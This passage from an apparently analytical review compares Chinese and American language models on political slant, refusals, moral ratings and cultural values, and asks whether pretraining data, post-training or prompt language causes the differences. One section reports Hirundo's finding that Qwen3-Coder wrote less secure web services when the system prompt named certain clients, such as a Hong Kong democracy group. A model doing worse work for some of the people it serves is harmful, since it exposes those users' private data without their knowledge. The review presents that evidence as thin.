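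Chinese models seem to refuse more often partly because the questions are sensitive, not just because the models are weaker or more cautious in general. To test this, Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on topics that people in China can discuss publicly. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions, whereas general weakness or caution should produce a similar gap.

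However, the control is limited because it counts only refusals. On many of the less sensitive topics, the government suppresses particular opinions and promotes its own account, so a model can answer safely by giving the official account. The smaller gap shows that Chinese models were more willing to answer these questions, but not that their answers were as balanced as those of American models.

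Both groups refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was smaller than the gap between the groups. This is more direct evidence that the developer matters than Buyl and colleagues' main contrast. It applies mostly to old models, though, since seven of the nine date from 2023 and only DeepSeek and GPT-4o date from 2025.

anoni.net's *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), a Chinese-language news digest, reports that the company Interpretic AI put the same questions in Chinese to Alibaba's recent model Qwen3.8-27B. Another language model judged 98 of the 113 answers to sensitive questions (86.7%) to be censored. This figure is not directly comparable with DeepSeek's 36%, because Pan and Xu identified refusals by keywords and length. Interpretic also had a commercial reason to report a high figure, since it was releasing a modified version of the model that it said censored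 only 3.5% of the answers. Interpretic did not name the judging model or say whether people had checked the judgments, and anoni.net had found no independent replication by 1 November 2026.

### The models of late 2026

In the widest recent comparison, the model evaluation company Vals AI asked models from several countries hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China (Ozerov, 2026, *How pro-China are Chinese models?*). The questions were in English, Russian, Spanish, and Simplified and Traditional Chinese. Vals AI scored the answers from −1 to +1 for "pro-China lean". An answer counts as pro-China if it agrees with official positions, describes the government in terms a Western liberal democrat would consider positive, or argues in favour of government authority.

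The main chart lists 25 models, apparently from the most to the least pro-China. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3.8 Max come first, and three GPT-6 models and Grok 4.7 come last. The lowest of the ten Chinese models, MiMo V2.6 Pro, is fourteenth, below the American models Laguna S 2.1, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and Gemini 4 Argon. If the order does reflect lean, the Chinese model is the more pro-China one in 106 of the 110 possible pairs of a Chinese and an American model. Country of origin is therefore a good guide to which model in such a pair leans further towards China, but not to how far a particular Chinese model leans.

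Pan and Xu's measures would miss much of this difference today. DeepSeek's latest model still refuses many political questions, but most other recent Chinese models rarely do. They often endorse the official position, though they can also be critical. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and listed documented violations. Readers of the chart can choose whether to count a refusal as 0, count it as +1 or exclude it, and this choice will affect DeepSeek's score far more than those of models that rarely refuse.

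Like EigenBench's kindness scores, these scores don't measure how faithfully a model represents someone else. A model playing a Chinese government spokesperson should score close to +1, and a score of 0 could mean it added criticisms the spokesperson would never make.

Ozerov also reports that the results varied with the test conditions. Most models gave more pro-China answers in Simplified Chinese than in English, and the effect was much larger for Chinese models. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, shifted in the same direction. The Chinese models' answers were generally less favourable to China when the models were told that a US company was using them, or when they were run inside coding-agent software. When Vals AI required a yes or no, some results changed substantially, and models reasoned more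 about which answer the test expected. In Chupilkin's endorsement experiment, changing the required answer also changed how DeepSeek compared with the American models.

A political position can also appear in tasks that don't ask for one. In some routine tasks, models inserted official Chinese terminology implying that Taiwan is part of China. One of them was OpenAI's latest image model, so American models can do this too.

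Other comparisons find a similar division between American and Chinese models, and variation among the Chinese ones. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech news report, describes how the German company Aleph Alpha tested models on 967 sensitive topics. Models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers in only 17% to 41% of cases. In the rest, they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. These figures show how much the Chinese models vary but don't compare them with American ones.

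LatticeFlow AI's *Political Bias Grows as the Adoption of Chinese AI Models Accelerates*, a September 2026 press release, reports that five Chinese models sat at the Chinese end of the company's bias scale in every category of Chinese politics tested. They often reframed a sensitive issue instead of refusing to discuss it. The Swiss company breaks answers into individual claims and builds the scale from the claims on which Chinese and Western models agree or disagree, with no human or AI judge. It presents the scale's midpoint as a neutral point found in the data. But a scale built from two groups' disagreements will tend to put the groups at opposite ends, and its midpoint depends on which models are in them. If both groups made the same false claim, it would not count as bias.

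LatticeFlow AI also concludes that bias grows with a model's capability, because Qwen 3.7 Max was further towards the Chinese end than the smaller Qwen3 32B in all six categories. These models belong to different generations, so Alibaba may have changed its data or post-training between them. Comparing several sizes from one generation would test the claim better.

### The Qwen analysis

In October 2026, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported on an analysis of Qwen by Hirundo, a company that assesses and modifies publicly downloadable models. Qwen did not acknowledge the violent suppression of protests in Hong Kong in 2019 or in Tiananmen Square. CBS News notes that American firms such as Airbnb and Uber use Qwen, so these omissions could affect products that users don't associate with China.

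Hirundo later published results, summarised by anoni.net, for Qwen3-Coder, a model for writing software. On its own set of 500 questions, Hirundo classed 46.6% of the model's answers as censored, slanted or propaganda before it retrained the model and 4.0% afterwards. Interpretic's figure for another Qwen model was 86.7%, almost twice Hirundo's original figure, but the two companies used different questions and criteria. Neither figure represents Qwen models as a whole. Like Interpretic, Hirundo was releasing its own modified version of the model it tested.

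A second part of Hirundo's work tested whether Qwen3-Coder treats clients differently. The researchers repeatedly asked it to write the same web service, where users register, log in and store private text. They changed only the sentence in the system prompt that named the client, then ran standard attacks on the programs. At least one attack succeeded on 70% of the programs written for an American defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the programs for a Hong Kong democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's private text, compared with about a third of those for a neutral client.

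If the result holds up, a model could do worse work for a party it serves without writing anything unfair about that party. The evidence is thin, because Hirundo tested one model and reported the task with the clearest gap out of 11. Hirundo also says it cannot tell whether anyone built the difference in deliberately. The result cannot count as a developer imprint without a comparison to American models, which might also write less secure code for some of these clients.

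### Moral dilemmas outside party politics

Studies of Chinese politics cover a topic on which American and Chinese models are most likely to differ. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (Powdthavee, 2026) compares models on more everyday moral questions. It mainly tests whether a model's moral judgments depend on how well public institutions work where people speak the language of the prompt. Six models rated the acceptability of actions from 1 to 5 in nine languages. The comparison below is between the one Chinese model, DeepSeek V3, and four American models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3.

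The institutional dilemmas involve officials, employers or the law. In one, a police officer stops an innocent driver late at night and offers to drop the matter for a small cash payment, and the driver pays. Others concern banned demonstrations, whistleblowing, favouring relatives and evading tax. The interpersonal dilemmas involve friends, relatives or colleagues. In one, someone pretends to be ill to avoid a close friend's celebration.

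The table gives the average ratings from the first study and a measure of the difference, r, from both studies. Across all pairs of one DeepSeek rating and one American rating, r is the share in which DeepSeek is stricter minus the share in which it is more lenient. An r of 0 means no tendency in either direction.

| Dilemmas | DeepSeek's average | American average | r, first study | r, second study |
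|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional, in Mandarin | 2.36 | 2.84 | 0.170 | 0.158 |
| Interpersonal, in Mandarin | 2.12 | 1.79 | −0.182 | −0.057 |
| Institutional, in English | 2.71 | 2.94 | 0.058 | 0.046 |

In the first study, DeepSeek was stricter than the American models on institutional dilemmas in Mandarin and more lenient on interpersonal ones, which is another interaction, here between model and topic. Averaging the two kinds of dilemma equally would almost hide it, with DeepSeek at 2.24 and the American models at 2.32.

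The second study, which used revised dilemmas and added versions that left it unclear how well the institutions worked, replicated only half of the pattern. DeepSeek was again stricter on institutional dilemmas, by nearly the same amount. On interpersonal dilemmas the difference shrank to −0.057, which was not statistically significant, so DeepSeek's leniency in personal matters is not established. The second study collected fewer ratings of these dilemmas, but that does not fully explain the change, because its 95% confidence interval (−0.141 to 0.032) excludes the first study's −0.182. Powdthavee suggests that changes in the models and the dilemmas were responsible.

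The institutional difference is more reliable but small. An r of 0.158 means that a randomly chosen DeepSeek rating would be stricter than a randomly chosen American one about 58% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. On Chinese politics, the Chinese model ranked higher in 96% of the pairs in the Vals AI chart. These percentages suggest that the groups are much further apart on Chinese politics, although they are not strictly comparable because ranking models by their averages removes the noise in individual answers.

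Powdthavee attributes DeepSeek's strictness to content moderation in Mandarin, one of several possible causes. This is hard to judge because the comparison pools different kinds of acts. Disapproving of an illegal demonstration would fit political moderation, but disapproving of a bribe could reflect an ordinary objection to corruption. The second study's 600 DeepSeek ratings also come from only 15 situations, each in several versions that the model rated repeatedly, so they show fairly precisely how DeepSeek V3 responds to those situations but less about how it would respond to new ones. The comparison also includes only one Chinese model, so the difference could be specific to DeepSeek.

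### Which represented views the comparison tests

A panel of Chinese and American models is most useful for representing views on which the two groups are likely to err in opposite directions, such as those of Hong Kong democrats, Taiwanese voters, Uyghurs, Chinese dissidents and the Chinese Communist Party. On these views, agreement is informative as well as disagreement. If opposing tendencies reduce u, the chance that two unfaithful models agree, to 0.05, then agreement in the earlier calculation would raise the probability that both models are faithful from 0.5 to about 0.95. Agreement would be much weaker evidence if it came from two American models that share a sympathy for Hong Kong's democrats, or from two Chinese models that both follow the official account.

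The comparison can also reveal value leakage affecting some parties with no connection to China. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* describes an experiment in which models were asked about human rights, opposition movements and ethnic minorities in other countries. Some Chinese models stopped discussing the country and recited China's official positions instead. Kimi did this in about a third of its answers on politically sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about a quarter. A Chinese model asked to speak for a minority in Europe might therefore bring in a position from a dispute that doesn't involve that minority, and comparing its answer with an American model's would help to expose this.

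Chinese models do not favour state authority on every issue. When LatticeFlow AI tested views on human rights in the United States, DeepSeek leaned towards human rights organisations, while Grok leaned towards the government and the military. In a panel asked to represent the American military, the differences among American models could matter as much as those between American and Chinese models.

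Dilemmas about bribery, protest and whistleblowing are an intermediate case. A comparison in Mandarin might detect an imprint there, but the difference found so far is so small that measuring it reliably would require many different dilemmas and models from more than one Chinese developer.

Comparing American and Chinese models is a much weaker test for views that neither country treats as politically sensitive. The Star's *China's Qwen and DeepSeek edge out US AI models* (December 2025) reported that Qwen and DeepSeek models ranked in the top six on a benchmark of alignment with Christian worldviews, ahead of several American models. The ranking is weak evidence of how faithfully any of them would speak for a Christian, but the models did not divide by country as they do on Chinese politics. The same may well be true for utilitarians, Kantians, wild animals and future people. China's content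 rules are unlikely to affect how models portray them, and American and Chinese models both tend to resemble American respondents on moral questions, so their errors on these views could easily coincide. In that case u would remain high, and adding a Chinese model to an American panel would contribute little.

Whether Chinese and American models describe the Confucian view differently could depend on the question. They might well disagree about whether a loyal official should criticise a ruler in public, because the answer has obvious implications for present-day politics. There is less reason to expect them to disagree about wild animals. The studies above mostly measured what models say in their own voice, so a direct test would ask both groups to answer the two questions as a Confucian and compare how much their answers differ on each.

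## Tracing a difference to pretraining, post-training or prompt language

If a Chinese model writes more warmly about Beijing's policies than an American one, its developer may have trained it to do so. But the model may also have learned from more Chinese text, or the researcher may have prompted it in Chinese. Only the part of the difference that comes from the developer's choices is a developer imprint.

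Researchers have separated these causes in three ways. They have compared a base model with its post-trained version. They have asked one model the same question in two languages, which holds the developer constant. They have also written a story in one language and told the model to reason in another, which shows whether the difference comes from the language the model reads or the language it reasons in.

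The comparison with base models splits any gap between two developers' finished models into two parts. If B is a base model's score and C the score of its post-trained version, then

C₁ − C₂ = (B₁ − B₂) + [(C₁ − B₁) − (C₂ − B₂)].

The first part already existed after pretraining. The part in square brackets is the difference between what the two developers' post-training did.

### Base models and their post-trained versions

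Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared base and post-trained versions of seven small models from seven companies: Mistral from France, Llama 3 and Gemma 4 from the United States, and Qwen 2.5, Baichuan 2, GLM 4 and Yi 1.5 from China. They wrote 79 scenarios about disputes between two unnamed countries, then filled in the names from 28 pairs of countries. In one scenario, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and interceptors shoot it down. One government blames a navigation error, and the other calls the incursion deliberate.

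Each prompt asked which country had acted more justifiably, with the countries labelled A and B. A base model may not answer a question properly, so the researchers measured the probability that each model gave to "A" and to "B" as the next piece of text. The score is the natural logarithm of the odds in China's favour. A score of 0 is neutral, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 for China, and +3 means about 20 to 1. The researchers swapped the order of the countries and the role of aggressor, and also asked which country had acted *less* justifiably. Their main analysis used the 31 scenarios in which preferences usually reversed when the question was reversed, since a model biased towards the letter A would choose it for both questions.

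The table gives the scores of the Chinese companies' models in English.

| Model | Base | Post-trained | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

The base models in six of the seven families were close to neutral, with scores from −0.73 to −0.15. GLM's base model was the exception, and Bladon and Bent suspect that the published "base" version had already been trained on some instruction data. After post-training, only Qwen clearly favoured China. Baichuan's score was not distinguishable from zero, GLM's was slightly below zero, and Yi's post-training moved it away from China.

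By the formula, the finished Qwen and Yi models differ by 3.63, of which 0.32 was already present in the base models and 3.31 arose in post-training. Both companies are Chinese, which suggests that the gap comes from the developers rather than their country.

All three Western models shifted against China, by between 0.72 and 2.04. Bladon and Bent therefore count six of seven models as shifting in the direction associated with the developer's country or region. The pattern is uncertain with so few families. A simple count gives p = 0.125, while a test that also uses the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032. A model can also count as shifting in that direction without favouring its developer's own country. Mistral moved against China, but it favoured France only when prompted in French (+0.45), not in English (−1.46).

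Qwen's preference did not depend on facts about real countries. Given invented names, Qwen favoured the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong most and the English-sounding Bretherland least. An instruction to answer as neutrally as possible reduced its preference by 56% on one form of the question and 36% on the other.

The scores changed more when the models had to explain themselves in a sentence or two before choosing. Qwen's fell from +2.91 to +0.84, and GLM's fell from −0.10 to −2.47, which puts a Chinese model well on the anti-China side. As in Chupilkin's endorsement experiment, asking for reasons changed which models looked biased.

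The near-neutral base scores may mean that post-training creates a preference, but Bladon and Bent acknowledge that it may instead make an existing one visible to a multiple-choice test. A base model has learned to imitate many kinds of writer, whose loyalties could cancel out in its predictions. Training it to answer in one consistent voice might bring out a preference that was already in the text it learned from. The test also depends on the model giving A or B a high probability. Mistral's base model gave the two letters a combined probability of only 0.04%, so its neutral score means little. Qwen's base model gave them over 99% and was still neutral, so Bladon and Bent lean towards the view that post-training created the preference in Qwen's case.

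These comparisons can't show which step of post-training caused the difference, or whether anyone intended it. Training a model to be helpful or to refuse certain requests could change how it portrays countries as a side effect.

### State media in the training text

Text that no AI developer wrote can also bias a model. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six studies of how government-controlled media affect models' answers.

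The researchers began with CulturaX, an open collection of training text in many languages, and searched it for passages matching news scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the rate reached 24%. Commercial developers rarely publish their training data, so the researchers tested their models indirectly by giving them the first half of distinctive state-media phrases. The models supplied the expected ending 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as for ordinary web text.

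The third study comes closest to showing cause and effect. The researchers continued the pretraining of Meta's Llama 2 13B on state-coordinated articles. After as few as 6,400 documents, the retrained model gave a more pro-government answer than the original in nearly 80% of comparisons when prompted in Chinese. The effect carried over to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems. Zuckerman's *How AI learned to love the Chinese Communist Party* mentions Japanese and Korean, and some effect in English. The experiment shows that such text can change a model without any post-training aimed at politics. It doesn't show how large the effect is in a commercial model, where the same articles are mixed with a vast amount of other text instead of being added all at once at the end.

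Two further studies compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine blinded annotators judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. The pattern also appeared with questions from real users. Osmonbekov's report on GPT-4o and Claude Opus appears to describe the same research, so it should not count as separate evidence.

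Because each model is compared with itself, these comparisons rule out the developer's nationality as the cause, but not post-training. If American companies do most of their post-training in English, their models could learn to criticise governments more readily in English than in Chinese, even without state media in the data.

The last study in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) looked beyond China, at 37 countries that are each home to 70% of a language's speakers. The less free a country's press was, the more favourably models described its government in the local language relative to English. This is only a correlation, since countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. But it would be odd for American developers to have arranged such a pattern on purpose, and the researchers suspect it is a by-product of training.

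### Whether the two results conflict

Bladon and Bent deny in their title that the data are to blame, while Waight and colleagues blame the data, but the two studies measured different things. Bladon and Bent's main result is about which country a model favours in generic disputes, posed in English, that deliberately leave out Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Hong Kong. Waight and colleagues measured how much more favourably a model writes about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. State media are most common in the training text on these subjects.

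Post-training and the training text in a particular language can both affect the same model's scores. In Bladon and Bent's test, the post-trained Gemma scored −1.01 in English and −0.40 in Chinese. Post-training could explain why it leans against China, and Chinese training text could explain why it leans less in Chinese.

Bladon and Bent's own figures give some evidence that the language effect exists before post-training, as it should if it comes from the pretraining text. All seven base models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, by an average of 0.32 (range 0.06 to 0.81). The average was 0.52 after post-training, but the increase was far from significant (p = 0.66). This evidence is weakened because Claude translated the scenarios into Chinese in the style of Xinhua, the state news agency, so the prompts may have called up state-media text by resembling it.

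The findings conflict on whether pretraining can also give a model a preference in English. Extra training on state media gave Llama 2 such a preference to some degree, but Qwen's base model, which was trained mainly on Chinese text, showed none. Running Bladon and Bent's scenarios on the retrained Llama, before and after the same post-training, would help show whether their test misses preferences that come from pretraining.

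Outside geopolitics, there is evidence that a preference can start in pretraining and grow in post-training. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo 3, whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They had each version respond to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, with 2,160 answers per statement, and used other models to classify samples of the training documents on the eight policy issues the statements covered. The base model leaned the same way as its post-trained versions but more weakly, for example towards more social welfare and against restricting migration. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 1.8 to 1 in the main pretraining data and 6.3 to 1 in the data for the first stage of post-training.

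Ceron and colleagues also report that the stances in the data and in the model correlate at 0.92 for the base model and 0.96 after the first post-training stage. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because each rests on only eight issues and the study's pretraining datasets, from three separate model families, correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. OLMo's answers would therefore probably match another developer's data almost as well as its own.

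A slant present in all these datasets becomes a bias that the models share. Testing only American models in Chinese would also miss much of the effect that Waight and colleagues found, because several of those models share it. Comparing each model's answers across languages reveals the effect, but can't show which language's answer is accurate.

### Prompt language and country of origin

The effect of the prompt's language, relative to that of the model's origin, varies by subject. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) combined 60 political issues from American and Chinese news, half about each country, with 100 everyday writing requests, such as a letter to a boss or the plot of a novel. Using three framings and two languages, they produced 36,000 prompts per model. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate the stance of each text, after finding that it agreed best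 with human annotators.

The table, calculated from their results, shows the percentage of texts favourable to the issue minus the percentage unfavourable.

| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −22.2 | +13.4 | +11.6 | +19.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | −27.8 | −10.6 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18.0 | +23.2 | −5.5 | −13.6 |
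| Qwen3 | −14.3 | +28.2 | −5.8 | −16.1 |

On issues about China, GPT-4o mini wrote more favourably in Chinese than either Chinese model did in English. Switching to Chinese raised the American models' average by 26 points and the Chinese models' by 42. The gap between the two groups was 9 points in English and 24 in Chinese, so testing only in English would have shown little difference between them.

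On issues about the United States, switching the prompts from English to Chinese made the American models somewhat more favourable and the Chinese models less favourable. Origin mattered more on these issues, with a gap of 13 points in English and 28 in Chinese. A text that is favourable on an issue is not always favourable to the country, because the US list includes closer ties between China and Russia in opposition to the United States, and the China list includes the treatment of Uyghurs.

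Lim and Röttger compared the effects of prompt language and a model's country of origin by measuring the distance between distributions of stances, where 0 means identical. Changing the language gave an average distance of 0.0663, slightly more than the 0.0559 from changing the country of origin. The study pooled the models from each country, so the result is more about countries than individual developers. Differences between GPT-4o mini and Llama, for example, don't count towards either figure.

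Pan and Xu found the opposite order for refusals. The two findings are compatible if refusals come mostly from training aimed at particular topics, while the tone of an answer depends more on the text in that language that the model was trained on. Neither study tested this explanation.

Chinese models do not always favour Beijing more when prompted in Chinese than in English. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a benchmark on Taiwan's sovereignty in which DeepSeek passed 5 of 10 questions in Chinese but only 1 of 10 in English. Qwen and Kimi also did worse in English. The paper infers that the developers intentionally promote Beijing's account to readers abroad, which goes well beyond the evidence. Qwen's and Kimi's scores each differed by only one question, and a gap as large as DeepSeek's would appear by chance about one time in seven. Still, Bladon and Bent's post-trained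 Qwen was also less pro-China in Chinese, at +1.92, than in English, so researchers shouldn't assume that prompt language always shifts answers in the same direction.

### The language of the story and of the reasoning

A prompt in Chinese usually changes both the language the model reads and the language it reasons in. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) varied the two separately. They used 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. Nine models judged every dilemma in four conditions, which paired an English or Chinese story with an instruction to reason in English or Chinese.

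For each model, the researchers calculated the percentage of people it judged to be in the wrong, and how much that percentage changed when they switched only the reasoning language or only the story language. On the Reddit dilemmas, switching the reasoning language changed it by 7.2 percentage points on average, and switching the story language changed it by 3.5. The averages were similar on the Chinese dilemmas, at 6.9 and 3.3. The percentage for Baidu's Ernie changed by more than 20 points when the reasoning language was switched, while Claude Sonnet 4's changed by less than 3 when either language was switched.

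The finding that reasoning language matters twice as much as story language applies only to the models' overall severity. Li and colleagues also counted how many individual verdicts flipped. The two languages flipped similar numbers on the Reddit dilemmas, but story language flipped more on the Chinese ones for several models. This is probably because reasoning in Chinese tends to make verdicts more lenient, whereas translating a story makes some verdicts harsher and others milder, and these changes cancel out in the average.

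Changing the language seems to have affected how harshly the models judged more than how they ranked moral concerns. Li and colleagues scored how much concerns such as care, loyalty and authority featured in each dilemma, then measured how strongly each concern predicted a harsh judgment. The ranking of these concerns stayed much the same in all four conditions, with an average correlation of 0.88.

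The instruction to reason in Chinese may have changed more than the language, because it described the model as "a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", which is close to a persona prompt. The Chinese reasoning was also about a quarter as long as the English, and some Chinese models often failed to reason in English when instructed to. Counting only models that mostly complied reduced the ratio on the Chinese dilemmas from about 2 to 1.6.

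Researchers comparing represented views therefore need to record the language of the reasoning as well as the language of the prompt. Two models asked in English to speak for a Confucian may reason in different languages, and the resulting gap would look like a developer imprint. Instructions don't always remove the difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini did not reason in Chinese even when told to. Bladon and Bent's experiment with mixed prompts shows that the language of the question can matter too. With an English scenario, translating only the question into Chinese moved Mistral's score from −3.02 to −1.09. When the scenario was in Chinese, the language of the question made almost no difference.

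### What China's rules require of developers

Pan and Xu set out the main Chinese rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites separatism or subversion of the state, endangers national security or harms the nation's image. Under Article 17, providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before release. Companies must also use lawful training data, screen out illegal content and retrain models to prevent it.

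A later national standard gives the details. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025, covers several stages at which values can enter a model:

- **Training data:** Developers must sample each source and reject it if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". They must then filter everything that remains. If they use foreign data, they must combine them reasonably with domestic data.
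- **Training:** Developers must treat the safety of the output as one of the main measures of quality. The standard suggests fine-tuning on examples that human annotators have labelled for safety.
- **Output:** At least 90% of sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks, which include harming the national image and undermining national unity.
- **Service:** Providers must check what users type with keyword lists, classifiers or other means.

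The standard requires models to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others. Its recommended tests include at least 500 questions that a model should not refuse, on subjects such as China's political system, image and history. This encourages developers to train models to give acceptable answers, which may partly explain why many recent Chinese models endorse official positions instead of refusing. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, notes that it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce its stricter parts.

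The rules cover pretraining data as well as later training, so regulation could also cause a difference between a Chinese and an American base model. Bladon and Bent's test is poorly suited to detecting this effect because filtering mainly removes text on forbidden subjects, which the test leaves out. A model that has never read about an event will also probably show ignorance of it more than a preference for China. The checks on what users type operate outside the model, so a researcher who downloads the weights won't see their effect.

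Some evidence suggests that the 2023 rules changed models' behaviour. The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before the rules took effect, and it refused far less often than the three later Chinese models. But ChatGLM has academic origins, which could also explain the difference. In its account of a 2025 enforcement campaign, the regulator says BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources, so at least one developer seems to have changed its training data in response to official pressure.

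The effect of such rules should be called a developer imprint only where the developer had a choice. A limit that every Chinese company must observe is better described as an effect of the country, and it should appear in all their models. The companies still decide how to comply and how far to go beyond the minimum, and differences between Chinese models can reveal those decisions.

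## Biases that American and Chinese models share

On many everyday moral questions, American and Chinese models both answer more like Americans than like Chinese people, and comparing the models with one another would not reveal this. The two groups of models often make different mistakes about Chinese politics, as we might expect given that Chinese developers work under different laws and train on more Chinese text.

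### Twenty models and two surveys

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two surveys to ten American models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to ten Chinese models from companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The first was a newer version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire than the one Costa and colleagues used, with 36 statements rated from 1 to 5. The second was a set of 19 questions from the World Values Survey about how justifiable actions such as divorce and euthanasia are, on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 517 Chinese and 515 American participants on the first survey, and 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American participants on the second.

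Each model took each survey 20 times in English and 20 times in Chinese under each of three system prompts, which gave it a Chinese nationality, an American nationality, or no nationality. The researchers averaged the 20 answers to each question, then rescaled every person's and every model's answers to have an average of 0 and the same spread, so that a habit of giving high ratings would not affect the result. They then measured the similarity between each model's answers and each person's. A similarity of 1 means that the two put the items in the same order with the same relative gaps between ratings, and 0 means no relationship.

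The main analysis used the answers without an assigned nationality. It compared Americans with models answering in English and Chinese people with models answering in Chinese. The researchers fitted the equation

similarity = a + bN + cO + dNO,

where N is +½ for a Chinese person and −½ for an American, and O is +½ for a Chinese model and −½ for an American one. On the World Values Survey questions, b was −0.30 and d was 0.03. The American models were therefore 0.30 + 0.015 = 0.315 closer to Americans than to Chinese people, and the Chinese models were 0.30 − 0.015 = 0.285 closer. Being made in China reduced the gap by only about a tenth. On the moral foundations questionnaire, the gap was about 0.18, and the researchers found no evidence that it depended on where a model came from.

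Haslett and colleagues conclude that all 20 models lean towards American values. The main World Values Survey result is based on only 15 of them, because three American and two Chinese models always refused certain questions, such as whether abortion is justifiable.

The human answers also complicate the result, because on the moral foundations questionnaire the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than of individual Chinese people. This could happen if the Chinese participants disagreed more among themselves. But all 20 models leaned towards Americans much more than the Chinese average did. On the World Values Survey, the Chinese average was closer to Chinese individuals, as one would expect.

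On the first survey, models and Americans rated statements about care higher than those about any other value, while Chinese participants gave them average ratings. Leaving out these statements shrank the gap on that survey by about a third, and Chinese and American models did not differ significantly in this respect. On the second survey, models and Americans found homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable than Chinese participants did, and corporal punishment less justifiable. The Chinese models were, on average, slightly more accepting of homosexuality than the American ones.

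### Chinese prompts and Chinese personas

Asking a model questions in Chinese and assigning it a Chinese nationality each made it slightly more similar to Chinese people. The table shows how much the similarity between a model and a person rose when each feature matched the person's nationality.

| Matching feature | Moral foundations | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt language | 0.017 | 0.042 |
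| Assigned nationality | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| Model's country of origin | 0.004 | 0.008 |

Switching from English to Chinese changes a model's similarity to both groups of people, so it narrows the gap between the two similarities by about twice the figure in the table, or 0.08 on the World Values Survey. Replacing an American nationality with a Chinese one narrows the gap by about another 0.08. Both changes together would still leave well over half of the gap, but each had several times the effect of choosing a Chinese model instead of an American one.

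Models told that they were Chinese nationals still answered more like Americans. Assigning a nationality is a simple persona prompt, so this result is directly relevant to how models represent other people. A different instruction might work better, since Wedgwood and colleagues found that most models came closer to the answers of a country's people when asked to predict those answers than when asked to play one of those people.

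Haslett and colleagues say they can only speculate about the causes, because developers keep their training data secret. One possibility is distillation. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of GPT models, which could have passed on those models' values. Another is that about half of the web's text is in English. A third is that developers in both countries train models to be harmless, which could raise their ratings for care. The study tested none of these explanations. Harmlessness training fits the care ratings better than the answers about casual sex. Comparing base models with their post-trained versions on the same surveys would help to test that explanation.

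Two surveys also cover only some of people's values. The researchers could not use the World Values Survey's questions about security and political regimes because the survey has no Chinese answers to them. American and Chinese models are likely to disagree on those subjects, so the finding is compatible with the large differences on Chinese politics.

*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026), by contrast, found differences between Chinese and American models on Hofstede's dimensions, a set of scales for comparing national cultures. Qwen closely matched Chinese culture on every dimension, while DeepSeek departed from it on some, and GPT and Llama matched American culture overall. But the Chinese models answered in Chinese and the American models in English, so this comparison, like Buyl and colleagues' main contrast, can't separate the effect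 of the developer from that of the language.

### Advice about family and work

Models can also share a bias in the advice they give. For *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) presented Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with ten personal dilemmas from users in ten countries. In one, an eldest child has a career opportunity abroad, but their ageing parents need regular support. Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3 rated the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a figure for the user's country, based on a related World Values Survey question.

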